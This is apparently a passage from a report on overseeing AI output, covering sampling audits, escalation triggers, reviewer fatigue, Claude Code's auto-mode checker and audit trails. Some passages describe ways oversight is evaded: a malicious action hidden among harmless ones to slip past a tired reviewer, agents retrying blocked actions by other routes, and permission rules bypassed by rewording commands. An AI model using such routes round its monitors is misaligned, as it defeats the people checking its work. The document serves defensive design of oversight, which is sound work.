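Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. If each of the agency's 12 reviewers spent half a day a week writing letters from scratch, the agency would need one or two more reviewers to keep up. That is a modest increase, though nobody has shown how much practice is enough.

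## What can reviewing a sample show?

Even rested, well-trained reviewers can't carefully read 10,000 letters a day. The benefits agency can have them read a few hundred and use the results to estimate how many of the rest are faulty, but only if it picks the letters at random, so that each has a known probability of selection.

The agency sends about 200,000 letters a month. Suppose officials read 300 and find nothing wrong. This proves only that those 300 are sound, and the other 199,700 could all be wrong. If the 300 were chosen at random, that is extremely unlikely, because they would almost certainly have included some of the bad letters. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, draw the same distinction for audits of AI answers. If officials picked the letters themselves, they might choose the short ones. Complaints would be an even worse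 guide, because people like the cleaner never make them.

Samples are often less random than they look. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at a Californian health system in which 31 physicians used an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts notes. The physicians rated 356 of 7,545 drafts (4.7%) and found an error that could have caused serious harm in 19 of them (5.3%). If the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3.4% to 8.2%. But the physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes the organisers wanted. Each physician produced between 10 and 809 notes, but the typical physician rated only 11, so the 5.3% figure gives too little weight to the heaviest users.

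### When no faults turn up

If a share p of all letters is faulty, a randomly chosen letter is sound with probability 1 − p, and n chosen letters are all sound with probability

(1 − p)^n

The agency wants to know how large p could be before a clean sample became very unlikely, and the usual threshold for "very unlikely" is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

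p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 300 randomly chosen letters are all sound, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its letters are faulty. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate might be zero or 0.9%, and the agency can't tell which from the sample.

The total number of items hardly affects the bound on the error rate, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. Three hundred letters with no errors give the same bound of about 1% whether the agency sent 200,000 or two million, but 1% of two million is 20,000 people. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of tests for AI models, checked 200 of the 980,323 records its screening had dropped and found that none belonged in the survey. For a simple random sample, that result would still allow about 14,700 wrongly dropped records. The real bound is less certain because the survey checked 40 records from each year,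 however many that year contained.

A bound also applies only to the group the sample came from. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) used AI to collect facts about plants and animals from scientific texts. Its first author rated 50 of the records and accepted them all. Using a slightly stricter formula than the rule of three, the paper puts accuracy at 92.9% or more, but warns that the figure is unstable with so few records. The AI had marked all 50 as high-confidence, so the bound doesn't apply to records without that mark.

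### Reviewers who miss faults

A reviewer who never notices anything will also report 300 clean letters. If reviewers have a catch rate s, they find a fault in a random letter with probability p × s, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

If reviewers catch 60% of faulty letters and find none in a sample of 300, the agency can conclude only that the fault rate is below about 1.7%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, reviewers would have to find no faults in 5,000 letters. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 833 hours, or about a month's work for six officials.

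The agency estimates the catch rate by planting faults. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted faults, their true catch rate could be as low as 45%. At that rate, if they found no faults in 5,000 letters, the fault rate could still be as high as 0.13%.

The agency should work out a separate bound for each serious kind of fault, using the catch rate for that kind, because an average catch rate can make quick reading look more useful than it is. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of faults when they spend ten minutes on a letter and 20% when they spend two. In 100 hours they could read 600 letters slowly, for a bound of 0.83%, or 3,000 quickly, for a bound of 0.5%. Quick reading gives the lower bound because the formula depends only on n × s. But the average catch rate combines faults that are easy to see with faults that nobody can see in two minutes. To find the false sentence in the cleaner's letter,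 for example, a reviewer has to open her file. Quick reading catches close to none of the faults of that kind, so no number of quick readings gives a useful bound on them.

### Reading risky letters more often

One letter in twenty mentions eligibility, which makes 10,000 a month. If the agency can't afford to have someone read all of them, it can at least flag them and sample them more heavily than the rest:

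| Group | Letters sent | Letters read | Faults found | Estimated faulty letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 190,000 | 1,900 | 2 | 200 |
| Total | 200,000 | 2,900 | 32 | 500 |

Reviewers read one in ten of the flagged letters and one in a hundred of the others, so each faulty letter they find counts for ten in the first group and a hundred in the second. They found 30 faulty letters among the flagged ones and 2 among the others, which gives a weighted estimate of 30 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 500 faulty letters, or 0.25% of all letters. Dividing the 32 faulty letters by the 2,900 read would give 1.1%, more than four times the weighted estimate, because flagged letters make up a third of the sample but only a twentieth of all letters.

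This works even if the flag is inaccurate. Choi and colleagues grouped AI answers by the model's stated confidence, and their estimates were right even though the models were badly overconfident, because they picked the answers to check at random within each group. The size of the error did depend on how they divided the checks among the groups. With 200 answers checked, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they took equal numbers from every group and 2.5 when they took numbers in proportion to each group's size.

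The margin of error for the agency's 500 comes from adding up the uncertainty in each group:

standard error = √(sum over groups of N² × p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here N is the number of letters in the group, n is the number read and p is the share of those with a fault. The flagged letters contribute about 2,900 to the sum and the unflagged letters about 20,000, so the standard error is about 151 letters and the 95% range is roughly 200 to 800. This calculation is rough because one group had only two faults. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged letters, where finding one more fault would have added 100 to the estimate.

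The split that minimises the standard error, known as Neyman allocation, would be about 630 flagged letters and 2,270 others, but it would reduce the error only from 151 to 146. Reviewers find about 30 faults per thousand flagged letters and one per thousand of the others. If they read letters before posting, the agency does better to keep sampling more flagged letters than this and accept a slightly less precise estimate.

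The agency still needs to correct the estimate for faults that reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 60% of faults in both groups, the estimate rises from 500 to about 830, or 0.42%. Reviewers may be more alert when they see a flag. If they catch 70% of faults in flagged letters but 40% in the others, the agency should correct each group's estimate before adding them, which gives about 930.

False alarms push the estimate the other way. If reviewers wrongly fail a share f of sound letters, the corrected fault rate is

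p = (share failed − f) ÷ (s − f)

If the officials wrongly fail one sound letter in a thousand, they would fail about two of the 1,900 unflagged letters even if every one were sound. The estimate of 500 faulty letters could then be 200 too high. The easiest remedy is to have a second official check the 32 letters that failed.

### Steps within an agent's run

An agent's trajectory may contain hundreds of steps, and sampling some of them looks like an obvious way to save time. If each step has a 0.5% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that a 200-step run contains at least one fault is

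1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

If one step in a 200-step run is bad, an official who reads 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of seeing it. To have a 95% chance, the official would have to read 190 steps, which is almost the whole run.

Sampling steps can still measure the agent across many runs. Suppose the agency has time to read 2,000 steps, either 20 steps from each of 100 runs or all 200 steps of ten runs. If it finds no faults in 2,000 scattered steps, the rule of three puts the fault rate below 0.15% per step, which still allows a fault in about 26% of runs. If it finds no faults in ten whole runs, the upper bound on the share of faulty runs is also about 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is a poor approximation for a sample of ten.) Neither method has an advantage as long as faults are independent and visible in a single step.

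Reviewing a sample of individual steps can miss an agent's mistakes. An agent that confuses two claimants at step 40 may spend the next 50 steps correctly updating the wrong person's record. The reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) read failed runs in order, with screenshots, and looked for the first action, omission or unsupported belief that seriously reduced the agent's chance of finishing the task. An omission has no step of its own to sample. Reviewers who look at one step at a time also can't see several of the other failures recorded there, such as repeated actions and loops.

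For these reasons, reviewing ten whole runs is usually a better use of the time. If the agency is mainly worried about wrongly merged records, it can instead take a random sample of merges and show the official both original records for each one. If a perfect reviewer found 300 sampled merges all correct, that would put an upper bound of 1% on the share of wrong merges, but the sample would not cover anything else the agent did.

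### Releasing or holding a batch

Factories have long used acceptance sampling to decide whether to ship a batch of goods. An inspector examines n items and accepts the batch if at most c of them are faulty. The agency could hold each day's 10,000 letters until the evening, read 300 at random, and post the rest only if the sample passed. At ten minutes a letter, reading the sample would take about seven officials.

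The choice of c involves a trade-off. The table shows how often a day's post would pass if reviewers have a 60% catch rate and no false alarms:

| True share of faulty letters | Passes if no faults are allowed | Passes if up to two are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 0.25% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 73% |
| 2% | 3% | 30% |

If the agency allowed no faults in the sample, it would hold back the post on more than a third of days at its ordinary fault rate of 0.25%. If it allowed two, it would release the post on most days when 100 people would get a faulty letter. A larger sample distinguishes good days from bad ones more reliably, but reviewing it takes more staff.

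A factory can inspect every item in a rejected batch or scrap the batch. The agency can't easily do either, because reading all 10,000 letters would take about 240 people and the claimants still need answers. But faults in generated text often share a cause. If the failed letters all misstate the sixteen-hour rule, engineers can correct the instructions and have the system rewrite every letter about that supplement, while the other letters go out. This method is less useful for agents, because their changes take effect as they work. The agency can avoid this problem by having the agent work on a copy of the records and applying the changes after the check.

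### Programmes that sample AI output

Utah has published an unusually detailed plan for reviewing an AI system built by Doctronic, a health technology company. The system renews existing prescriptions after asking patients about their health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the prescription goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, which the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes as random sampling.

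Starting with full review is sensible because nobody knows the fault rate yet and there are few renewals to check. If doctors found no unsafe renewals and missed none, the first phase would bound the share of affected patients at 1.2%, and the first two phases together at 0.24%. Reviewing a percentage of each month's renewals is harder to defend, because the bound then depends on the month's volume. Reviewing 5% of 400 renewals means checking 20, which gives a bound of 15%, while 5% of 40,000 is 2,000, which gives 0.15%. A fixed number of reviews would have been a better rule for the early months of the third phase. The agreement also lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing score for them.

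Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the programme was still in its first phase seven months after it began. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure is lenient because it requires only one approval out of two. The doctors work for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. An earlier status note, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about three months.

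Fierce Healthcare also reports that the second phase will sample 10% of cases, but the agreement requires review of every case. For 1,000 patients, sampling could mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000, and a bound of 3% instead of 0.3%.

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that uses British government guidance to answer questions, is much closer to the agency's letters than a prescription renewal is, because a renewal is still a decision with a few possible outcomes. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the public record from Britain's technology department, covers a four-week test in 2025 with up to 2,000 users. It says people assess answers for accuracy and completeness, alongside automated scoring, but gives no sampling rate. The only human check it describes after an answer reaches a user is the user's own, and the chatbot encourages users to read the linked pages.

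Kaiser Permanente, an American health provider, ran a ten-week pilot before introducing AI note-taking across 40 hospitals and 600 medical offices. Greene writes in *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* that the quality checks drew on feedback from clinicians. Such feedback can reveal new kinds of fault but can't show how often faults occur.

### After an update

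A fault rate applies only to the version of the system that wrote the letters. Suppose the agency reads 300 letters a month, or 15 a day, and a model update raises the fault rate from 0.25% to 1%. Reviewers who catch 60% of faults would then find one about every 11 working days, instead of every 44. By the time they found the first one, the agency would on average have sent about 1,100 faulty letters.

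If the agency instead reads 300 letters on the first day after an update, it has an 84% chance of finding at least one fault. Finding one wouldn't prove that the update made things worse, because the chance at the old rate was 36%, but it would give engineers something to investigate that day. They can also run a few hundred old enquiries through both versions before switching and compare the replies, which puts no claimant at risk.

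The agency has to know when the model has been updated. GOV.UK Chat's record lists the exact model version in use, and the team watches for changes to it. But the fault rate can also rise when the model stays the same. If Parliament changed the sixteen-hour limit and nobody updated the system's rules, the system would keep applying the old limit and produce more incorrect letters.

Reviewers can change too. Naito points out that an institution sees only the errors it detects. If the fault rate doubles while tired reviewers' catch rate halves, the number of faults they find stays the same. The agency can tell a stable system from a deteriorating one with inattentive reviewers by planting faults regularly. Taylor's health system plans to track how much of each AI-drafted note physicians edit, partly to notice if they become less vigilant. An editing rate can't replace a catch rate, but it is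 easy to track, and a sudden fall in it is a warning.

### Rare and concentrated harms

Suppose the system puts a stranger's bank details into one letter in 100,000, or about two a month. A random sample of 5,000 letters from that month has only a 5% chance of including either of the two. To be confident that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, reviewers who never miss an error would have to read 300,000 letters and find none, and the agency sends fewer than that in a month. Sampling is unsuitable for a harm this rare and serious. Instead, software could compare every account number in a letter with the claimant's file, or the agency could stop giving the letter-writing system access to account numbers.

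An ordinary fault can also be rare overall but common within a small group. Imagine that 400 of the month's letters go to people whose working hours change from week to week, and that half of these letters are wrong. Those 200 letters add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall fault rate, and a random sample of 300 would probably contain none of the 400. If the agency suspects a problem, it can sample that group separately. Reviewers who catch 60% of faults would find about 18 by reading 60 of the 400 letters. Someone has to think of the group first, so it is useful to ask welfare advisers which groups are coming to them for help.

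### The letters nobody read

The agency estimated from its sample that 500 letters were faulty, of which reviewers had found 32. It can't identify the people who received the other 468 or so.

Government auditors have the same problem with human errors. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, checked how Utah had handled renewals and terminations over six months in 2023 for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It sampled 140 of 193,009 people, found mistakes in six cases, and estimated that Utah had made mistakes for 5,233 people. (Applying the sample's error rate to everyone would give about 8,300, so the auditors presumably weighted their sample.) This evidence is strong enough to require a state to fix its process, but it doesn't identify the 5,227 or so affected people outside the sample.

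There was a 1% chance that anyone would read the cleaner's letter if the agency's software didn't flag it, and a 10% chance if it did. A reviewer who read it might still have missed the false sentence. The ICO objects to spot checks because the decisions nobody checked had no meaningful human involvement. That objection is correct in her case, however well the agency designs its sample.

A sample can still help the cleaner indirectly if the agency acts on what it finds. When a reviewer finds "no point in applying" in someone else's letter, the agency can correct the system's instructions, pull the files of everyone who asked about the supplement in the past few months, and write to those who work fewer than sixteen hours. The agency would then find the cleaner even though no reviewer had read her letter. This search costs more than reviewing the sample, so the agency should budget for it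 before the review starts.

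## When should the system stop and ask a person?

The cleaner's letter had at most a one-in-ten chance of being included in the benefits agency's random sample. An escalation trigger, a rule or score that makes the system pause and pass an item to a person, can improve on those odds by selecting the items most likely to do harm before they take effect. But every item it selects takes reviewers' time and attention, so a system that asks about everything isn't necessarily the safest.

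### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the agency's agent wants to merge two records. Let p be the chance that the merge is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the reviewer's catch rate and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the reviewer stops a share d of the harmful merges, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the agency also pays c. The review is worth having when

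p × d × L > c, or p > c ÷ (d × L)

If a wrong merge costs €5,000 to fix and a review costs €2 (about four minutes of an official's time at €30 an hour), the threshold for escalating a merge depends on how often the reviewer catches wrong ones. If the reviewer catches 60%, the agency should escalate any merge with more than a 0.067% chance of harm, or one in 1,500. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, the threshold rises to 0.29%, or about one in 340.

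A weak reviewer justifies fewer escalations because the agency gets less for each €2 review, but the agency then has a greater need for other safeguards. If a merge has a 1% chance of harm, the expected loss without a review is €50. A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong merges cuts the total expected cost to €22, including the review. One who catches 13.6% cuts it only to about €45, so the agency would do better to find another way of preventing wrong merges.

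Reviewers also refuse harmless requests. Yan's participants wrongly refused 5.9% of the actions their assistant needed to take. If reviewers refuse harmless merges at the same rate, and each refusal costs €10 in delay, the threshold at a 60% catch rate rises from 0.067% to about 0.086%.

When L is very large, it makes sense to escalate every such action, because nobody can estimate p precisely enough to rule out a review. If an action could cost €500,000 and reviews have a 60% catch rate, the formula justifies a review even when p is only 1 in 150,000.

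The formula assumes that the agency has enough reviewers. If it doesn't, it has to rank the items, and ranking them by the chance of error alone wastes reviews on faults that a reviewer can do little about. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, multiply that chance by how easily someone could correct the error and how serious it is, then divide by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Nearly all the answers selected by either ranking were wrong, but the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of those selected by the fuller ranking, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk alone.

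Despite this gain, the fuller ranking left more serious errors unreviewed overall, and in one run it skipped all 60 answers that overstated the scope of their evidence. No people took part. Fixed rules determined which errors counted as correctable, and these rules gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer. An official can stop a misleading letter without knowing how to rewrite it, so the agency should probably rank by how likely the reviewer is to catch the fault rather than by how easy it is to repair.

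### Kinds of trigger

To use the formula, the agency needs some indication of p or L for each item. Five kinds of trigger can supply one:

| Trigger | A case it catches | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, for example on payments, publication, personal data or irreversible acts | The agent tries to email bank details to an outside address | The agent copies the wrong address into a thousand records, and each change is reversible |
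| The model's uncertainty | The system invents a deadline, and the date differs each time it drafts the letter | The system applies an out-of-date limit with the same confidence every time |
| Disagreement between models | One model misreads "12 hours a week" as "12 hours a day" | Both models rely on the same out-of-date rule |
| A checker's risk score | A command would delete every archived record | A deletion resembles something an official approved earlier |
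| The agent's own request | The agent finds two claimants with the same name and no dates of birth, and asks which is which | The agent treats two blank addresses as a match and finds nothing to ask about |

Fixed rules are easy to apply and predictable, but they often depend on exact wording. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that a rule requiring approval for commands beginning "git push", which send code to a shared copy, doesn't apply if the agent puts an option between "git" and "push". A rule that escalated letters containing "eligible" or "entitled" would likewise miss a letter that used "no point in applying" instead.

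A rule based on the recipient works better here. The agency could escalate every letter about the disability supplement when the recipient's file shows fewer than sixteen hours of work a week. That would stop both versions of the cleaner's letter, including the one that only leaves out the limit, because the rule doesn't depend on the letter's wording. It would still fail if her file had the wrong hours.

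### How well confidence predicts error

Researchers usually measure a confidence score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the scores of sound and faulty letters follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that escalates 10% of the agency's sound letters would also escalate about 37% of the faulty ones at an AUROC of 0.75, but only about 18% at 0.6. Reviewers who catch 60% of the faulty letters they read would then stop about 22% of all faulty letters at the higher AUROC and 11% at the lower.

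In long outputs, confidence scores are often closer to chance than to perfect at separating correct parts from errors. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks with a single correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices or predicting a program's output, so they could mark every small part without relying on anyone's judgement. Among parts of the same answer, such as individual numbers in a matrix, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for whole lines were more informative. A confidence score may therefore help a reviewer find the paragraph that contains an error more reliably than the error itself.

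Amit and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made models more accurate but lowered their AUROC by about 23% on average. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but reviewers may find those errors harder to pick out. The study used matrices, which are very different from benefits letters, so the exact figures may not apply to the letters.

Another method is to have the model answer the same question several times and check whether each claim recurs, because invented details tend to vary. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compared many ways of scoring this consistency on biographies and factual descriptions. The best reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80 for single claims and at most 0.72 for sentences. In one test, removing the least consistent half of the claims raised the share that were true from 72% to about 90%. But removing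 half the claims from the letter could remove the supplement its reader needs to know about, and the method can't score a rule that the model left out.

Agents seem to be poor at judging their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on three models to estimate their chance of success on 100 hard programming tasks. After reviewing a finished attempt, the agent using GPT-5.2-Codex put its chance at 73% on average, but its actual success rate was 35%. The other two were also far too optimistic. An agency can allow for overconfidence by requiring a higher estimate before the agent may proceed without asking a person. That would help little here, because the estimates barely separated success from failure, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

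Asking the agents midway how confident they were didn't reliably help identify runs that would fail. Two of the agents usually became less confident as the work went on, but by about the same amount whether they went on to succeed or fail. An agency that stopped its agent whenever its confidence dropped would interrupt good runs nearly as often as bad ones.

Disagreement between the models was also a poor guide to when to ask a person in this experiment. In 87% of cases, all three made the same prediction before starting work about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs in a finished attempt, all three agreed in only 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. So if the agency wants a second model's opinion on a letter, it should ask the model to look for errors rather than ask whether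 the letter is correct.

These models are several generations old, and training can improve such estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on records of past runs in text-based games and a simulated shop. Its AUROC for predicting failure rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Most of the gain came from recognising at the outset which tasks it would fail. Telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task remained harder. Such estimates would help the agency decide which jobs to give to a person from the start, but would be less useful for stopping a two-hour run at the right moment.

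### When the agent asks

An agent can ask for help only if it notices that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes necessary information from tasks and gives agents a way to ask a person for it. With complete information, the models solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide when to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. Training a mid-sized model to ask better questions improved its judgement, so the gap may well narrow.

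Whether an agent should ask also depends on how busy the person is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents competing for one person's attention. An agent can sometimes find the answer itself, for example in a project's tests or past discussions, which leaves the person free to help another agent. The benefits agent could search old letters for a missing date of birth before interrupting an official. But it shouldn't guess the date just because the official is busy.

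### Learning to defer

In selective classification, as statisticians call it, a system handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Its designer chooses a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold leaves the system with fewer cases and, if the confidence scores are reliable, a lower error rate on those it keeps.

This takes no account of who receives the hard cases. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being right about whether two records match, and officials get such cases right 70% of the time. A threshold of 90% would send the case to an official and make a mistake more likely. Learning to defer, a method from machine learning research, avoids this by training the system on the person's record of errors as well as its own. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the quantity that the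 training minimises, which in simplified form is the average over all cases of

(1 − g) × (1 if the person is wrong) + g × (1 if the machine is wrong)

Here g is the probability that the machine handles the case. The average is lowest when the system defers exactly the cases where the person is less likely than the machine to be wrong.

The method needs a right answer for every training case, so it can be trained on questions like whether two records belong to the same person. A letter to a claimant has no single right answer, but the agency could still use the method for letters by asking a narrower question, such as whether a draft contains a false statement about eligibility.

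The system may also learn too little from the cases it doesn't send to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a problem in which the system learns the right answer only after an expert reviews a case, and cases waiting in the queue add a penalty. At the agency, a system that learned only from escalated letters would get no feedback on faults in the letters it sent without review. The random sample of unflagged letters provides that feedback.

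### When reviewers tire

So far the catch rate has been a fixed number. If it falls as the workload grows, each extra escalation also makes the reviewer slightly worse at everything else in the queue. Let s be the drop in catch rate that one more review causes, and H the expected number of harmful items already in the reviewer's queue. An extra escalation is then worth it only when

p × d × L > c + s × H × L

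Suppose an official already gets 200 requests a day, two of them harmful, and one more request lowers the catch rate by 0.1 percentage points. The extra request then adds €10 in expected harm (0.001 × 2 × €5,000), which is five times the cost of reviewing it. At a catch rate of 60%, this raises the threshold for asking from a 1 in 1,500 chance of harm to 1 in 250.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect for a coding agent. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each of 125 actions a risk score, and the system escalated every action above a threshold to one reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum after 65 reviews in total.

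| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the system escalates too little, dangerous actions go ahead without a review. If it escalates too much, the tired reviewer approves them.

The study had no human participants. Turan simulated the tired reviewer with a formula based on an assumed fatigue curve. Three AI personas judged which actions were risky, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). Asking about everything turned out worse than asking about less, but as Turan acknowledges, this result follows almost directly from the assumption that reviewers tire.

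The 64% figure is also not one to aim for, because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or a block. In an office where one request in a thousand is harmful, the best share to escalate would probably be far lower. More reviewing capacity also helps. In the table, doubling it from 25 to 50 while still escalating everything cut the dangerous actions let through from 57% to 39%, slightly more than choosing the best share to escalate did.

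An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a system that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that escalated 26% resisted the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Zhang and colleagues designed a learning-to-defer system that accounts for fatigue. It counts how many cases the person has already taken and uses that count when deciding whether to give them the next one. In one of their example curves, the person's accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% after a warm-up and then falls towards 50%. The system was more accurate than methods that assumed constant accuracy, but it was tested on classifying images, and the people were again simulated.

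### Fatigue in real reviewers

There is little evidence about how quickly real people tire, apart from the decline among Anthropic's testers. Zhang and colleagues mention a single example, a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of people reviewing agents' work, followed 400 people for months through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The share they approved rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about all code.

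Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation but can't rule out that the agents' code improved, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. The fall in comments is weaker evidence of habituation than it looks, because reviewers have less to say about a change they approve than about one they want redone. The study also didn't plant faults in the code, so it can't show whether reviewers came to miss a larger share of faults.

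None of these studies shows how the catch rate changes after 20, 50 or 200 reviews in a day, which the formula requires. The agency could estimate this for its own reviewers by recording when in the day each one saw each planted fault. With five planted faults a day, getting more than a rough estimate would take months.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode in Claude Code combines fixed rules with a checker, and usually sends a blocked action back to the agent instead of asking a person. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, each action goes through these steps, with a few exceptions:

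1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or require approval. It suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else, such as shell commands and network requests, to an AI checker.
4. If the checker blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.

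When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it described a checker that works in two stages. A quick filter, set to block uncertain actions, first gives a yes or no. The checker then reasons at length about only the actions the filter flags, which clears most of the false alarms.

The checker receives only part of the trajectory. When Claude Code itself calls the checker, it passes on the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's commands and other tool calls, except simple lookups. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the checker, and the results of tool calls, which might include hostile instructions from a web page. As a result, the checker may be unable to trace where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or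 made it up.

Auto mode has a built-in rule that absolutely prohibits sending data such as code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, but Anthropic warns that a custom list replaces the built-in rule unless it explicitly includes the defaults.

The user can lift many of the other blocks, including those on overwriting shared code history and releasing software to live systems, by naming the exact action, such as "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo". Anthropic finds that when the checker lets a dangerous action through, it has usually identified the danger but wrongly treated a vaguely related remark as permission. A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", but unlike a fixed rule, these may be lost if the software condenses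 the conversation during a long run.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's earlier test, an agent would take about 5,000 actions to reach twenty mistaken blocks. In practice, false alarms cluster, because repeated blocks usually mean the checker lacks information about the organisation's systems.

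The limit on blocks is a weak defence against an agent that keeps trying. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. If a checker blocked nine in ten dangerous attempts, and the attempts were independent, an agent that tried three different ways would have a 27% chance of getting at least one through before anyone heard about the problem.

The limit has even less effect when nobody is there to ask. Anthropic originally ended an unattended run when it reached the limit. According to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. An organisation that leaves agents running overnight would have to arrange its own alert.

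The benefits agency couldn't copy this design unchanged. Claude Code can let an agent edit project files freely because engineers can see the changes and restore the old version. An edit to a live claimant record might stop someone's payment that night, so the agency would have to send those edits to the checker or have the agent work on a copy. Auto mode's rules wouldn't help the cleaner, because the agency did ask the system to send her a letter. The agency would still need the rule based on her working hours.

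## What must be recorded so that the work can be reviewed later?

Sampling and escalation bring work to a person within hours or days, but some faults are discovered only when someone complains months later. By then the official who reviewed the letter has forgotten it, and the system that wrote it may have changed several times. An audit trail is a record that lets someone reconstruct what the system and its overseers did.

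With a good audit trail, the benefits agency can find out why the woman who cleans offices read that there was "no point in applying", look for other people affected by the same cause, and give her an answer based on evidence. The trail also helps establish which person or team was responsible, since the agency can't blame the software.

### What a useful record holds

| | Letter | Code change | Agent's trajectory |
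|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The prompt and template in force that day | The task the engineer gave the agent | The task, the standing instructions and the agent's permissions |
| Sources read | The claimant's file and the rules, as they stood then | The files and documentation the agent opened | Every record, page and message the agent opened |
| Version | The model and its settings | The model, the agent software and the starting code | The model, the agent software and the tools |
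| Actions and results | Any searches, with their results | Commands, with their arguments and test results | Each tool call, with its arguments and result |
| Edits | The first draft and the text posted | The lines changed, and later corrections | Each record before and after the change |
| Review | What the official saw, opened, changed and decided | Comments, approvals and the version approved | Each prompt as it appeared, the answer and any interruption |

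Version control already keeps much of this for code, but it doesn't normally keep the engineer's request to the agent, which may be the only evidence of what the change was supposed to do.

The review row is the easiest to do badly. "Approved by user 117 at 10:42" doesn't show whether the official had the claimant's hours on the screen, or how many letters the official had already reviewed that day. Without those facts, an investigator may blame an official who never had a fair chance of finding the fault.

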